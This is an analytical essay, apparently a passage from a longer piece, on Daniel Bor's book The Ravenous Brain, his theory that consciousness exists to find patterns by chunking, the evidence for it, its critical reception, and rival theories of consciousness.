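# Daniel Bor's The Ravenous Brain and its theory of consciousness

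## The book, its starting assumptions and its reviews

*The Ravenous Brain* (Basic Books, 2012) is a popular science book about consciousness by the British neuroscientist Daniel Bor. Bor argues that consciousness evolved to find useful patterns in information. Once a person has consciously worked out a pattern, the brain can use it automatically, which frees consciousness to look for the next one. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Science of “Chunking,” Working Memory, and How Pattern Recognition Fuels Creativity* (2012), Bor writes that consciousness serves mainly to find "structured chunks of information" among the items held in working memory. He also calls consciousness an "accelerated knowledge-gathering tool" in the University of Sussex's *Sussex neuroscientist explains why we’re hungry for puzzles* (2012).

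Bor finished a degree in philosophy and psychology at Oxford in 1997 and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at Cambridge under Adrian Owen and John Duncan. He moved to Sussex in 2010, returned to Cambridge in 2017, and joined Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) as a senior lecturer in 2021. His laboratory works on ageing and dementia, and on using information theory to study the neural basis of consciousness, according to QMUL's *Dr Daniel Bor*. His father's stroke first drew him to neuroscience, but he came to study consciousness through memory research. In a review for Times Higher Education, *The Ravenous Brain*, Tristan Bekinschtein (2012) remembers Bor at Cambridge developing his ideas on attention and working memory through experiments with Owen and Duncan. Bor's theory of consciousness clearly reflects his background in working-memory research.

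### Four terms and eight chapters

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as how coffee tastes or a toothache feels to the person having it. Bor uses "awareness" to mean the same thing. Researchers usually distinguish conscious level, which is how awake and aware a person is, from conscious content, which is what the person is aware of at a given moment. For example, an anaesthetic changes the level, while turning from a coffee to a newspaper changes the content.

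Attention selects and strengthens some information at the expense of the rest. The senses deliver far more than anyone could use, so something has to filter it. In a 2013 review for Metapsychology, also titled *The Ravenous Brain*, Gustav Jahoda explains that Bor describes this filter as a contest. Large groups of neurons compete through their electrical activity. The strongest recruit others and suppress their rivals until one coalition wins and its information enters consciousness. Jahoda adds that the philosopher Herbart proposed something similar two centuries ago, with ideas in place of neurons.

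The winner of the contest enters working memory, the short-term store that holds a few items for use, such as a phone number while someone dials it. Bor puts its limit at about four items in humans and three or four in monkeys. People get round the limit by chunking, or recoding several items as one.

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain events that is jointly sufficient for a given experience. Experimenters typically look for one by keeping the stimulus the same and comparing brain activity when a person notices it with activity when the person misses it. Finding a correlate does not by itself explain consciousness, because a complete list of the events that suffice for seeing red would still leave open why those events feel like anything.

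The book has eight chapters, listed in Santa Clara University Library's *The ravenous brain*. Bor begins with philosophy and the evolution of the brain, then turns to the limits of the unconscious mind. The fourth chapter is about attention and the contents of consciousness, the fifth is about the brain regions that support awareness, and the sixth is about which other creatures are conscious. The last two cover severe brain damage and mental illness, and a short epilogue follows.

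### The brain as an evolved information processor

Bor's first assumption is that the brain is a biological computer and that consciousness arises from the information it processes. His reason is evolutionary. In *The Hunger*, Joseph Graves (2015) summarises the argument as the claim that brains evolved because organisms need to process useful information, meaning information that raises their chances of surviving and reproducing. Jahoda gives the steps in between. Even the simplest organisms have built-in devices that guide their dealings with the outside world, which is a crude kind of information processing. Organisms were copied with small changes, by trial and error, and the few lineages that survived acquired more complex ways of using information. Eventually some animals could learn, and so build an internal map of their world. Early on, animals also acquired what Bor calls a "value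 system", which at first represented what was good or bad for the organism and later grew into the emotions.

Bor draws an extended comparison between evolution and thought. In a passage from the epilogue, which a reader posted in Chinese translation on the Goodreads page for *The Ravenous Brain*, he writes that an organism may store accurate "ideas" about its environment in its DNA, its proteins or its brain. Learning by changing DNA is inflexible and succeeds only occasionally, whereas a nervous system learns quickly. He also likens bacteria in a stable environment, which mutate little, to middle-aged adults who already know enough to get by and stop looking for new ways of doing things.

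Bekinschtein, a self-described purist about evolutionary theory, found that "ideas in the DNA and RNA" did not really work, but did not explain why. The problem is probably that a lineage of bacteria cannot entertain an idea, doubt it and drop it, as a person can; the variants that fit their surroundings badly just leave fewer descendants. If "idea" is a metaphor for whatever selection has left in place, it does no harm, but then the resemblance between evolution and thought is no evidence about what consciousness is for, which Bor needs psychology and brain imaging to show.

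Graves has a more specific complaint about Bor's claim on animal learning and the risk of death that some ideas carry. He points out that natural selection favours learning only if learners out-reproduce non-learners, which can happen even when learning makes an early death more likely. Suppose half of all learners live to breed and raise six young each, while eight in ten non-learners live to breed and raise three. Learners then average 3 young per animal born and non-learners 2.4, so learning spreads even though more learners die before breeding. The same reasoning applies to Bor's claim, in the University of Sussex announcement, that a love of puzzles is beneficial because innovation can lead an animal out of danger and save species from extinction. Saving the species is not enough for selection to favour a love of puzzles, because the individuals who have it must leave more offspring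 than those who don't.

Graves also noted that Bor leaves out sexual selection, the spread of traits because they help win mates. If musical or verbal cleverness attracted partners, some of the human drive to find patterns may not have needed a survival benefit to evolve. Neither point damages the basic premise, and Graves thought the chapter argued effectively that the brain is a biological computer.

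Jahoda's worry, which comes from psychology, is about what decides the winner when coalitions of neurons compete. Jahoda writes that Bor sometimes treats instincts, emotions and values as driving forces without really explaining how they fit with the activity of the neurons. An information-processing account could include them, for instance by letting values bias the competition toward whatever matters to the animal, but that would be a fairly large addition to the theory.

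### What philosophical intuition can settle

Bor told Times Higher Education that he had enjoyed the apparent logical crispness of philosophy as an undergraduate but found some of it vague beneath the surface. His first chapter dismisses many philosophical debates and scrutinizes Descartes in particular, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Ravenous Brain*. Descartes held that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. Bor counters with the case of Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. Graves found the example powerful. It shows that the mind depends on the brain, but not that the two are the same, since a dualist could still say that brain damage affects the mind's behavior the way a damaged piano spoils a healthy pianist's playing.

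The chapter rests on a general rule, reported by Bekinschtein, that most philosophical arguments rely on intuition and so should inspire experiments rather than serve as endpoints. The hardest test for the rule is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. As Times Higher Education's *Output* describes it, someone sits in a room with a set of instructions for handling Chinese characters, which mean nothing to that person. Questions come in, the person consults the instructions and passes out other characters, and to those outside it looks as though someone in the room is answering in Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce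 real understanding. The broad one is that human minds are not computer-like information-processing systems and must result from biological processes that a computer can at best simulate.

The broad conclusion contradicts Bor's first assumption, so he has to answer it. The headings in his first chapter, which another Goodreads reader copied out, go from "can a laptop really understand chinese?" to "the most complex object in the known universe" and then "the case for artificial consciousness". That order suggests that his reply appeals to scale. The argument would be that people judge the room by picturing one clerk with a manual, but a program that could really hold a conversation might have to be as intricate as a brain, and nobody has trustworthy intuitions about what such a system would understand. This is a decent reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't answer Searle's stated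 argument that rules for manipulating symbols contain no meanings, however many rules there are.

A Goodreads reviewer who sides with Searle remarks that Bor's replies rest to some extent on intuition, and that Bor admits this. The reviewer is referring to Bor's answer to Thomas Nagel, whose essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" argues that objective facts about a bat leave out what it is like to be one. The criticism is fair, because if Searle and Nagel cannot settle the question by intuition, neither can Bor. The computer view of the mind is then a working assumption, though scientists can still get a lot done with it.

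Another reader reports that Bor also discusses the story of a child who grows up in a black-and-white tower and learns every fact about colour, and that he maintains the child would know what red is. The reader objects that people can measure ultraviolet light, which many birds see, without knowing how it looks to a bird. This example shows that learning the facts does not give a person the experience, but it leaves open whether the experience is anything more than brain activity. The same reader accuses Bor of ignoring the gap between brain activity and experience, which seems a little harsh, since Jahoda reports that a later chapter tackles subjectivity with the help of a "daring mathematical model".

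### Animals and machines

Bor thinks that consciousness comes in degrees. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Ravenous Brain* (2012), quotes him as saying that it evolved "in an incremental way", and something that evolved gradually is unlikely to have appeared all at once in humans. According to Jahoda's summary, Bor concludes that a stepwise continuum of consciousness probably extends down to rather simple creatures, which raises ethical questions about how people treat them.

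Bor's evidence is mostly behavioural. Many animals show signs of stress in impoverished surroundings, as if they too were hungry for information. Some birds plan new uses of tools to get food, and in one experiment rooks raised the water level in a vessel by dropping stones into it. Monkeys did well on a difficult gambling task, which Bor takes as a sign that they are aware of their own knowledge. In such tasks an animal makes a judgement and then bets on it. If it bets high mainly when it is right, it seems to have some access to how sure it is. Bor regards self-awareness as a by-product of a deep intellect and a rich conscious life, not as a requirement for consciousness.

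Graves valued this chapter highly and expected readers to accept consciousness in bonobos more readily than in crows. Doubt about crows is reasonable, because rooks that drop stones into water show intelligence, and inferring experience from intelligence needs a further premise. Bor's premise is that consciousness exists to find new and useful patterns, so finding them is a sign of it. The rooks are weaker evidence for readers who do not already accept his theory. The gambling results are better evidence, although a monkey might learn to bet low on the kinds of problem where it has usually lost a reward, without any insight into its own mind.

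Bor holds that a sufficiently complex computer might be conscious, because if consciousness comes from processing information, the material that does the processing should not matter. Jahoda took the possibility seriously and asked whether an astronomical number of connections would be enough by itself. Nothing in Bor's account of human consciousness suggests that it would. In that account, consciousness depends on a competition for attention, a small store for the information that wins, and a search for structure in that information. A machine with as many connections as a brain but none of this organisation would have no better claim to consciousness than a telephone exchange. Jahoda's question is therefore a good objection to "sufficiently complex" taken literally, but Bor's own theory supplies a more careful criterion.

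It also does not address a deeper disagreement about whether computation is sufficient for consciousness. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, challenges the assumption that it is, and ties consciousness to being a living organism. Seth works at the same Sussex centre where Bor was a research fellow when the book came out. The question remains unsettled. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), argues that experts do not know whether machines can be conscious, and that conscious AI in the near term might be impossible but is not obviously so. Bor's position remains respectable, but it is still an assumption, as it was in 2012.

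### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and most often praised its clarity. Jahoda recommended it "without reservation", Publishers Weekly admired the conversational style, and Graves wanted it used in training physicians, psychiatrists and psychologists. According to Bor's QMUL page, the Wall Street Journal named it a best book of 2012, Times Higher Education made it book of the week, and the Scientific American Book Club chose it as its main September selection.

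Some of the praise came from people who knew Bor. Bekinschtein says in the review that the two had met at Cambridge, that he liked Bor, and that he was biased before opening the book. Owen and Duncan, Bor's two doctoral supervisors, both wrote endorsements; Owen's is on the page of the bookseller Powell's. The publisher also trimmed what it quoted. Laura Sanders, in *BOOK REVIEW*, for Science News, called Bor's ideas "tantalizing, but not as definitive as he occasionally makes them seem". The quotation on Page-A-Day's *The Ravenous Brain* stops at "tantalizing". The reviewer in Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* wrote that Bor had packed a great deal of information, "perhaps too much", into a small book, and on the publisher's page an ellipsis replaces those three words. The publisher also chose the lines there from Nature, New Scientist and the Wall Street Journal, where Sam Kean praised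 a "masterly overview", so they deserve the same caution.

The complaint that the book is too full has some support. Bekinschtein had to "muddle through" parts of the second chapter, on evolution, before enjoying the rest. The Marginalian's writer thought some parts verged on reductionism, which treats the mind as nothing more than its mechanisms.

Two readers on Goodreads raised a more important problem for the theory, which is how the book defines consciousness. One had to wait until about the middle of the book for Bor to tackle the definition, and the other found none at all. Bor would presumably give the defence that Bekinschtein reports, that consciousness is a theoretical construct like memory or attention, which scientists can study without first agreeing on a definition. That is reasonable for a survey of the field but riskier for a theory about what consciousness is for. If "conscious"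 gradually comes to mean "the kind of processing that finds patterns", the central claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Scientific American's reviewer, who thought much of the theory was common sense, also judged it untestable.

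## Consciousness as a search for patterns

Bor's theory starts from a puzzle about working memory. Humans can hold about four items in it, hardly more than monkeys can, although a monkey's brain is only about a fifteenth the size of a human's. This capacity therefore can't explain why only humans write symphonies. Bor thinks the difference lies in how much people pack into each item.

### From a flood of information to a few chunks

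*Working Smarter, Not Harder* (Gabrieli and Preston, 2003) gives the example of the letters FBICBSNCAAPBS. Hardly anyone could repeat all thirteen after a brief look, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, NCAA and PBS has only four things to remember.

Bor sees chunking as a second round of compression, after attention has filtered the information. Attention mostly leaves things out, whereas chunking keeps the information and recodes it, using either a structure in the items themselves or a link to something the person already knows.

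In extracts reprinted by The Marginalian, Bor divides chunking into three stages: searching for chunks, noticing and memorising them, and using them. Only the last is largely automatic. A child learning to read has to work out that c, a and t make "cat", while an adult sees the word and can think about the story. Once using a chunk is largely automatic, people are free to look consciously for patterns among words or ideas, and each pattern they find makes others easier to spot. Bor describes analogies as patterns of patterns, and counts a good strategy for finding patterns as a pattern too.

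Bor calls the search for chunks "the main purpose of consciousness", which is a much stronger claim than that chunking is useful. The best reason to believe him is that awareness seems to be greatest while people are learning a skill and to fade as they master it. Learner drivers think about every gear change, while experienced drivers change gear as they talk. If consciousness were mainly for carrying out skilled actions, it ought to be most involved when people are most skilled, but the opposite is true. A toothache is a conscious experience with no obvious search in it. This doesn't refute a claim about the main purpose of consciousness, but it does cast some doubt on the word "main", because feelings and idle perceptions make up a lot of waking life.

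Bor admits that the hunger for patterns often leads people to see patterns that aren't there, and he gives astrology and religion as examples. People are so keen to find a pattern, and so satisfied once they have, that they don't check it properly. Some errors of this kind are probably unavoidable, since a mind cautious enough never to accept a false pattern would also miss many real ones.

The word "satisfied" is relevant to Jahoda's question about emotion. Any scene or list of numbers contains a huge number of patterns, nearly all of them useless, so something has to make a few seem worth pursuing. Jahoda quotes Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, though Jahoda thinks it is exaggerated and only partly true. Bor's own language of hunger and satisfaction suggests that feelings steer the search.

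### The runner who remembered 80 digits

Bor's most striking example is an undergraduate with an average memory who learned to repeat 80 random digits. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published the experiment in 1980, and Chase and Ericsson described it at greater length in *Skilled Memory* (1980). An experimenter read out one digit a second and the student repeated the list in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He started at about 7 digits and, according to Bor, reached 80 after some 20 months. *Skilled Memory* reports over 250 hours of testing across 25 months.

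For four days the student repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups could not be times, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War.

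Chase and Ericsson tested whether his span depended on the race times. On one day they used only lists that they thought he could not turn into times, and his average span fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as converting 564 to 6:04. A few days later they used only lists of plausible times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

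He needed more than race times to reach 80 digits. According to Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, he could keep only three or four groups in order. His progress stalled at 18 digits, which he remembered as three groups of four plus a last six that he repeated under his breath. He got past this by combining groups into sets, with two groups of four digits followed by two groups of three, and remembering each set as a unit. He stalled again when the sets grew to more than four groups each, until he added another level by dividing them into smaller sets.

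Two other people took part, and their results suggest that the second kind of grouping was essential. One was a woman who invented a code based on dates and times, in which 9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She never planned how to arrange her groups, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. The other was also a long-distance runner. The experimenters taught him the student's whole system, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where the student had been at that point. Three people are a small sample, but the second runner's progress is fairly good evidence that the method mattered more than any unusual talent.

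Bor concludes that one slot in the student's working memory, which at first held a single digit, came to hold as many as 24. Chase and Ericsson, who ran the experiment, instead attribute most of the improvement to long-term memory. By the end, the student could recall well over 90% of the digits from an hour's session, more than any short-term store could hold. In another test, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before repeating the list. This should have erased anything he was retaining by rehearsal, but he forgot little except the final group. When Chase and Ericsson stopped him in the middle of a list to ask what he was thinking, he had in mind only the latest one to three digits, the group of three or four before them, and whatever that group meant to him.

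His capacity for other material had not changed either. When they tested him on consonants after three months of practice with digits, he managed about six. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (2019) draws the same conclusion from several similar cases, attributing the gains to long-term memory working alongside a short-term store of fixed size.

Bor is right about the student's method but wrong, or at least imprecise, when he says that the student more than doubled his working memory capacity. Bor's three stages still fit the case quite well. The student worked out each code while holding a few digits in short-term memory, where Bor places the search, and then stored the result elsewhere. The codes also became faster and more reliable with practice, as Bor would expect of chunks in use.

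"Near world-record mile time" is too vague to bring back 3:49.2 in particular. Chase and Ericsson inferred that some further process, which never appeared in the student's descriptions of his own thinking, tied the phrase to the exact digits. This fits Bor's theory less well, because part of the memorising seems to have happened outside the student's awareness, even in this very deliberate feat.

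### What the brain does when a task gets easier

In 2003 Bor, Duncan, Wiseman and Owen looked for the brain activity behind chunking. They first tried out the task on more than 400 volunteers at the London Science Museum, who watched a sequence of locations on a four-by-four grid and then touched the same locations in the same order. Some sequences moved along rows, columns or diagonals and traced familiar shapes, while others had no such structure. Both the museum volunteers and those who later did a four-location version in a brain scanner remembered the structured sequences better. As people took in the structured sequences, activity was higher in the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, in the parietal cortex and in the fusiform cortex, a region on the underside of the brain involved in recognising objects.

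In their commentary, Gabrieli and Preston explain why this result was unusual. In almost every imaging study, prefrontal activity rises with difficulty. Harder tasks also take longer and produce more mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the extra activity reflects a particular mental operation or effort in general. Here the easier sequences produced more prefrontal activity, which chunking explains much better than effort does. The parietal result is less clear-cut. During the 6 to 10 second pause before people answered, parietal activity was higher for unstructured sequences, presumably because they were harder to keep in mind.

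In *A Common Prefrontal-Parietal Network for Mnemonic and Mathematical Recoding Strategies*, Bor and Owen (2007) extended the idea to numbers. People remembered a sequence of numbers better if it followed a mathematical rule or if they had studied it beforehand. Both kinds of chunking engaged the prefrontal-parietal network, even though both made the task easier. This supports Bor's theory because it suggests that the network handles chunking in general and isn't specific to shapes or arithmetic.

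The memorised sequences are slightly puzzling, though, because if the brain uses old chunks automatically, people who already know a sequence should not need much help from the network. Bor could reply that they still had to notice that they knew it, and that a sequence learned for an experiment is far less automatic than a familiar word. That is plausible, but it makes searching for a chunk harder to distinguish from using one.

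The prefrontal cortex's role in chunking is also unclear. In *Resolving the Electroencephalographic Correlates of Rapid Goal-Directed Chunking in the Frontal-Parietal Network*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2019) recorded scalp electrical activity in 18 Chinese students as they combined parts into written characters. The students took about 1.5 seconds to add a radical, a standard component with its own meaning or sound, and got 99% right. They took 3.3 seconds to add loose strokes and got 84% right. When they added radicals, fast rhythms increased over the back of the head from about 350 milliseconds and over the front from about 400. The researchers suggest that the back of the brain joins the parts and the front then evaluates the result. If so, prefrontal activity in chunking tasks may have more to do with evaluating a pattern than with finding it. However, the two periods overlap, so the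 evidence that joining comes before evaluation is modest.

A larger gap separates all these experiments from a theory of consciousness. The volunteers were aware of the locations and numbers whether or not there was a pattern, so differences between the conditions reflect chunking rather than consciousness. Bor links chunking to consciousness because he thinks both rely on the same brain network, but two processes can share a brain region without one being the purpose of the other. A more direct test would compare people who noticed a pattern with people who missed it in the same sequence.

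### Patterns learned without awareness

If the brain could search for patterns just as well unconsciously, there would be no reason to think consciousness evolved to do it. Bor therefore argues that the unconscious is severely limited in handling complex information. Jahoda thinks Bor "effectively demolishes" a widely reported experiment that seemed to show the opposite. Bor also dismisses eureka moments, in which a solution seems to come from nowhere after a period of unconscious work.

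Jahoda was not fully convinced. He mentions the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described ideas coming to him suddenly when he wasn't working on the problem. This is weak evidence, because the ideas could have come from unconscious work or from a rest and a fresh start. Jahoda's better point draws on the book itself, where Bor describes an "unconscious statistical machine" that turns raw information into a detailed model of the world, including how the world is likely to change. Such a machine must be finding complicated patterns.

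Psychologists have studied this sort of learning for decades. In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could then tell which new strings obeyed the rules more often than chance would allow, though they could not state the rules. Reber called this implicit learning. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of unbroken nonsense speech made from a few invented words. The infants then reacted differently to the words than to syllables that straddled two words, although the only clue was how often one syllable followed another. Picking words out of a stream of sound is a form of chunking, and this is awkward for Bor in particular because he ties language closely to chunking.

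Long practice also gradually turns a series of movements into a chunk. Pang and colleagues distinguish this spontaneous chunking from the quick, deliberate kind in their own experiment. Spontaneous chunking depends critically on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex.

Bor has a partial defence, because these experiments don't show that anyone can learn a complex pattern among things they never consciously perceived. Reber's participants saw the letters and were unaware only of the rules. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau argued in 1990 that the participants might just have remembered which pairs of letters went together, which would be conscious knowledge of small chunks. The infants were also awake and listening.

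They show that people can pick up patterns without deliberately looking for them, which makes the strong version of Bor's claim hard to accept. A narrower version fits the evidence better. Unconscious learning generally relies on repetition, whereas the runner heard 3492 once, noticed that it could be a mile time, and then decided to treat other digits the same way. Consciousness may be what lets people find a new pattern quickly and turn it into a strategy, which would still be an important function.

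### Testing the theory on chess players

At least one part of Bor's theory can be tested, although the reviewer in Scientific American wrote that the theory "cannot be put to the test". If the prefrontal-parietal network searches for new chunks while automatic processes handle old ones, its activity should drop as people become expert and rise again when their expertise stops working.

Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, tested this with 11 chess masters, three of them grandmasters, and 11 weaker players. Masters remember positions from real games very well because they recognise familiar groups of pieces. A board with randomly placed pieces has few such groups, so in Bor's terms masters should start searching for patterns. Participants lay in a scanner and watched series of pictures, each shown for two seconds, and pressed buttons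 whenever a picture repeated. Different series showed normal boards, scrambled boards, faces, objects or scenes.

The prediction held in one of the seven regions that Bor and Owen had identified. In the left parietal region, activity in the masters rose from 0.65% above baseline for normal boards to 0.99% for scrambled ones. In the weaker players it rose only from 0.69% to 0.82%. The right parietal region showed a similar difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The other five regions, all towards the front of the brain, did not show the predicted difference between the groups. In one of them, the anterior cingulate cortex, the weaker players had more activity than the masters on both kinds of board.

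The result is also harder to interpret than those of Bor's own experiments, because difficulty may again have played a part. The masters were right 98% of the time with normal boards and 89% with scrambled ones, and nine of the 11 said that the scrambled boards were harder. Most of the weaker players found the two about equal. Extra effort could therefore partly explain why the masters' activity rose more, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the masters did even worse on scenes, at 82%, and their left parietal activity for scenes was only 0.29%. Players who reported keeping track of more pieces on the scrambled boards also tended to show a larger parietal increase, as expected if the region helps to find groups.

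Bartlett and colleagues suggest that spotting repeated pictures was too simple a task to trigger a full search, and that a harder one might involve the other regions. That may be true, but counting the parietal result as support while attributing the missing prefrontal results to the task risks making the theory as untestable as the reviewer said. In a fair follow-up, researchers would give masters a harder task and state in advance which prefrontal regions should respond.

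Even a complete success would have tested only chunking, since the masters were conscious of every board. To test the claim about consciousness, experimenters would have to change whether people are aware of the items. They could flash patterned sequences too briefly for anyone to see, then check whether people had learned the pattern. Bor's theory predicts that they would learn little or nothing new, at least when the pattern is complex and appears only a few times. If they learned it as well as people who saw the sequences clearly, that would be strong evidence against his account of what consciousness is for. Bekinschtein hoped the book would inspire laboratories to test the limits of consciousness in this way, including its role in chunking.

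## The prefrontal-parietal network and the rival theories

In March 2012, a few months before the book came out, Bor and Anil Seth published a technical paper on the theory's basis in the brain. They propose that sensory areas supply particular contents, such as a colour or a face, while the prefrontal-parietal network, together with the thalamus deep in the brain, supports consciousness whatever its content. The network consists of the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top of the back of the head. Both regions become active in almost any demanding or novel task.

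### Evidence for the network

Some of the evidence comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye views a different picture, people usually see one for a few seconds and then the other, although the pictures don't change. Lumer, Friston and Rees (1998) scanned people during these switches and during a control condition that looked much the same but involved no rivalry. The switches activated only the prefrontal-parietal network and visual areas beyond the first stage of visual cortex. In a follow-up, participants pressed no buttons, and activity in the network still rose and fell with activity in the visual areas, so hand movements couldn't explain the result.

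In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so closely that people often miss the first. When they miss it, they also answer questions about it less accurately, so a difference in brain activity between seen and missed images might reflect only better performance. Lau and Passingham (2006) found two conditions in which people identified a shape equally well but reported seeing it more often in one than in the other. Only the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, was more active in the condition where people reported seeing the shape more often. This is probably the cleanest result that Bor and Seth cite, though it supports only the prefrontal half of the network.

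Davis and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers different doses of the anaesthetic propofol while playing them sounds of varying complexity. Lateral prefrontal activity fell as the volunteers became less conscious, but so did their understanding of sentences and their later memory for them, so the drop in activity may have had more to do with language than with consciousness.

Brain scans show only that activity accompanies an experience, so Bor and Seth also cite cases in which the network is disrupted. Del Cul and colleagues (2009) tested patients with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex. The patients were less likely than healthy people to report seeing a briefly flashed number, even when they named it correctly. In two other studies, magnetic pulses over the right prefrontal or right parietal cortex made people worse at noticing changes between two grids of faces.

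### Attention, working memory and chunking

Other researchers have linked the prefrontal-parietal network to attention, working memory and executive control (the ability to direct thought and action towards a goal). In Bor's own experiments, chunking activated the network even more than mental arithmetic did. Bor and Seth propose that these abilities are the core psychological components of consciousness. In their view, people need them together mainly when an automatic routine fails, usually because a problem is new or complicated.

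This proposal depends on attention being necessary for consciousness, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch and colleagues deny. They point out that people can take in the gist of a scene in a fraction of a second, apparently too fast for attention to help. Bor and Seth reply with an experiment by Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011). When participants had to track several moving objects, 88% failed at first to notice a photograph of a scene, compared with 4% when the scene was their only task. More of the participants tracking objects could classify the scene when questioned afterwards than had noticed it at first, so 88% may overstate how many saw nothing, but attention clearly made a large difference.

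Other experiments are harder for Bor and Seth to explain. Koch's group found that an image left a longer after-image when people could see it, but a shorter one when they paid attention to it. If attention and consciousness went together, both should have changed the after-image's duration in the same way. Bor and Seth suggest that attention may have been suppressing a useless illusion, which is possible but rather convenient. Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2008) recorded magnetic signals from the brain while people looked for a stimulus so faint that they saw it about half the time. One band of fast brain rhythms accompanied seeing the stimulus, and a higher band independently accompanied attending to its location. Bor and Seth answer that both effects were largely in early visual areas, so they don't show that attention and consciousness separate in the prefrontal-parietal network. That is fair,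 but it leaves the separation in visual cortex unexplained.

### Three other theories

Bor's theory most closely resembles global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In Baars's account, many unconscious processes compete for access to a central workspace, and the information that gets in becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long connections, which are especially dense in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, and that information enters it through "ignition", a sudden burst of activity across these regions.

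Bor adopts most of global workspace theory, including the competition and the small central store. He adds chunking to explain what the store is for. Broadcasting makes information available to many systems, but that doesn't explain what they do with it. Bor proposes that they search it for useful patterns. Bor and Seth complain that Dehaene's version lost much of the psychological detail in Baars's, which had linked the workspace to working memory. Bor and Dehaene would probably agree in nearly every case about which experiences are conscious, so Bor's theory is better seen as an extension of global workspace theory than as a rival.

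Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is presumably the "daring mathematical model" that Jahoda mentions. Tononi holds that consciousness is the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The simplest measure of this takes the information the whole system carries about its own past and subtracts what each part carries about its own past.

Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off at random, and each then copies the other. Anyone who looks at both afterwards can work out how both started, which is 2 bits of information. Looking at A alone reveals how B started but nothing about A's own past, and vice versa. The integrated information is therefore 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, the pair still carries 2 bits about its past, but each unit now carries 1 bit about its own. The integrated information is then 2 − (1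 + 1) = 0 bits, because the two units are separate and don't form a system.

Bor and Seth accept that consciousness involves integrating information, and describe chunking as a way of reshaping that information. But Bor cares whether the information contains a useful pattern, whereas Tononi's measure counts the 2 bits from the two units that copy each other like any others, even though the units are only exchanging random noise. Tononi also allows that any system with enough integrated information is conscious, whatever it is made of and whether or not it has attention or working memory. Seth has defended a weaker view, in which integration is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, which fits Bor's theory much better.

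In Victor Lamme's theory, signals first travel from early visual areas to later ones, and the person begins to experience something when the later areas send signals back. If these feedback loops include the prefrontal-parietal network, the person can report the experience. If they stay within the back of the brain, the person has an experience but cannot report it.

Bor and Seth do not dispute the first kind of loop, but they question how anyone could verify the second kind of experience. The usual evidence for it comes from experiments in which people glimpse a grid of letters. They can name only about four, yet they feel that they saw them all, and they can name most of any one row if a cue indicates that row immediately afterwards. Bor and Seth suggest that a weak, unselective form of attention covers the whole grid. This may be right, but if attention can be spread that thinly, it is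 hard to imagine any experience that would count as occurring without attention.

### Seeing a change and noticing it

An obvious weakness of the rivalry experiments is that people notice when the picture switches. Knapen and colleagues (2011) found that right prefrontal-parietal activity lasted longer when a switch took longer to complete. Artificial switches of the same length, made by changing the pictures, produced similar activity, which suggests that the network was responding to the switches rather than causing them. Bor and Seth concede that the cause of the switches is unclear, but maintain that activity in the network reflects what people consciously see.

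Two experiments that removed the need for people to report what they saw made even this doubtful. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues describe both in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017). Frässle and colleagues (2014) inferred which picture people were seeing from reflexive eye movements. When participants simply watched, activity in the network was much lower, especially in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Brascamp and colleagues (2015) arranged the pictures so that people could not tell when a switch had happened, and found no detectable change in the network.

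The second result is less damaging than it sounds because if nobody can notice a switch, it isn't clear that their experience has changed. Bor and colleagues call this a contentious issue. The first result is more of a problem because the participants could see the switches. However, brain scans can miss the activity of small groups of neurons. In *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content*, Kapoor, Besserve and colleagues (2018) studied individual neurons in monkeys and found that the prefrontal cortex processed what the animals saw separately from the stage of the task. So the prefrontal cortex does carry information about conscious contents, and not all of it comes from the demands of the task, but this doesn't show that conscious experience depends on this region.

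### Whether consciousness needs the prefrontal cortex

Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, argue that consciousness doesn't require the prefrontal cortex, and cite Bor and Seth as an example of the common assumption that it does. Their most vivid case is Patient A, who lost most of both frontal lobes to surgery. He later toured a neurological institute in a group of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of his prefrontal cortex.

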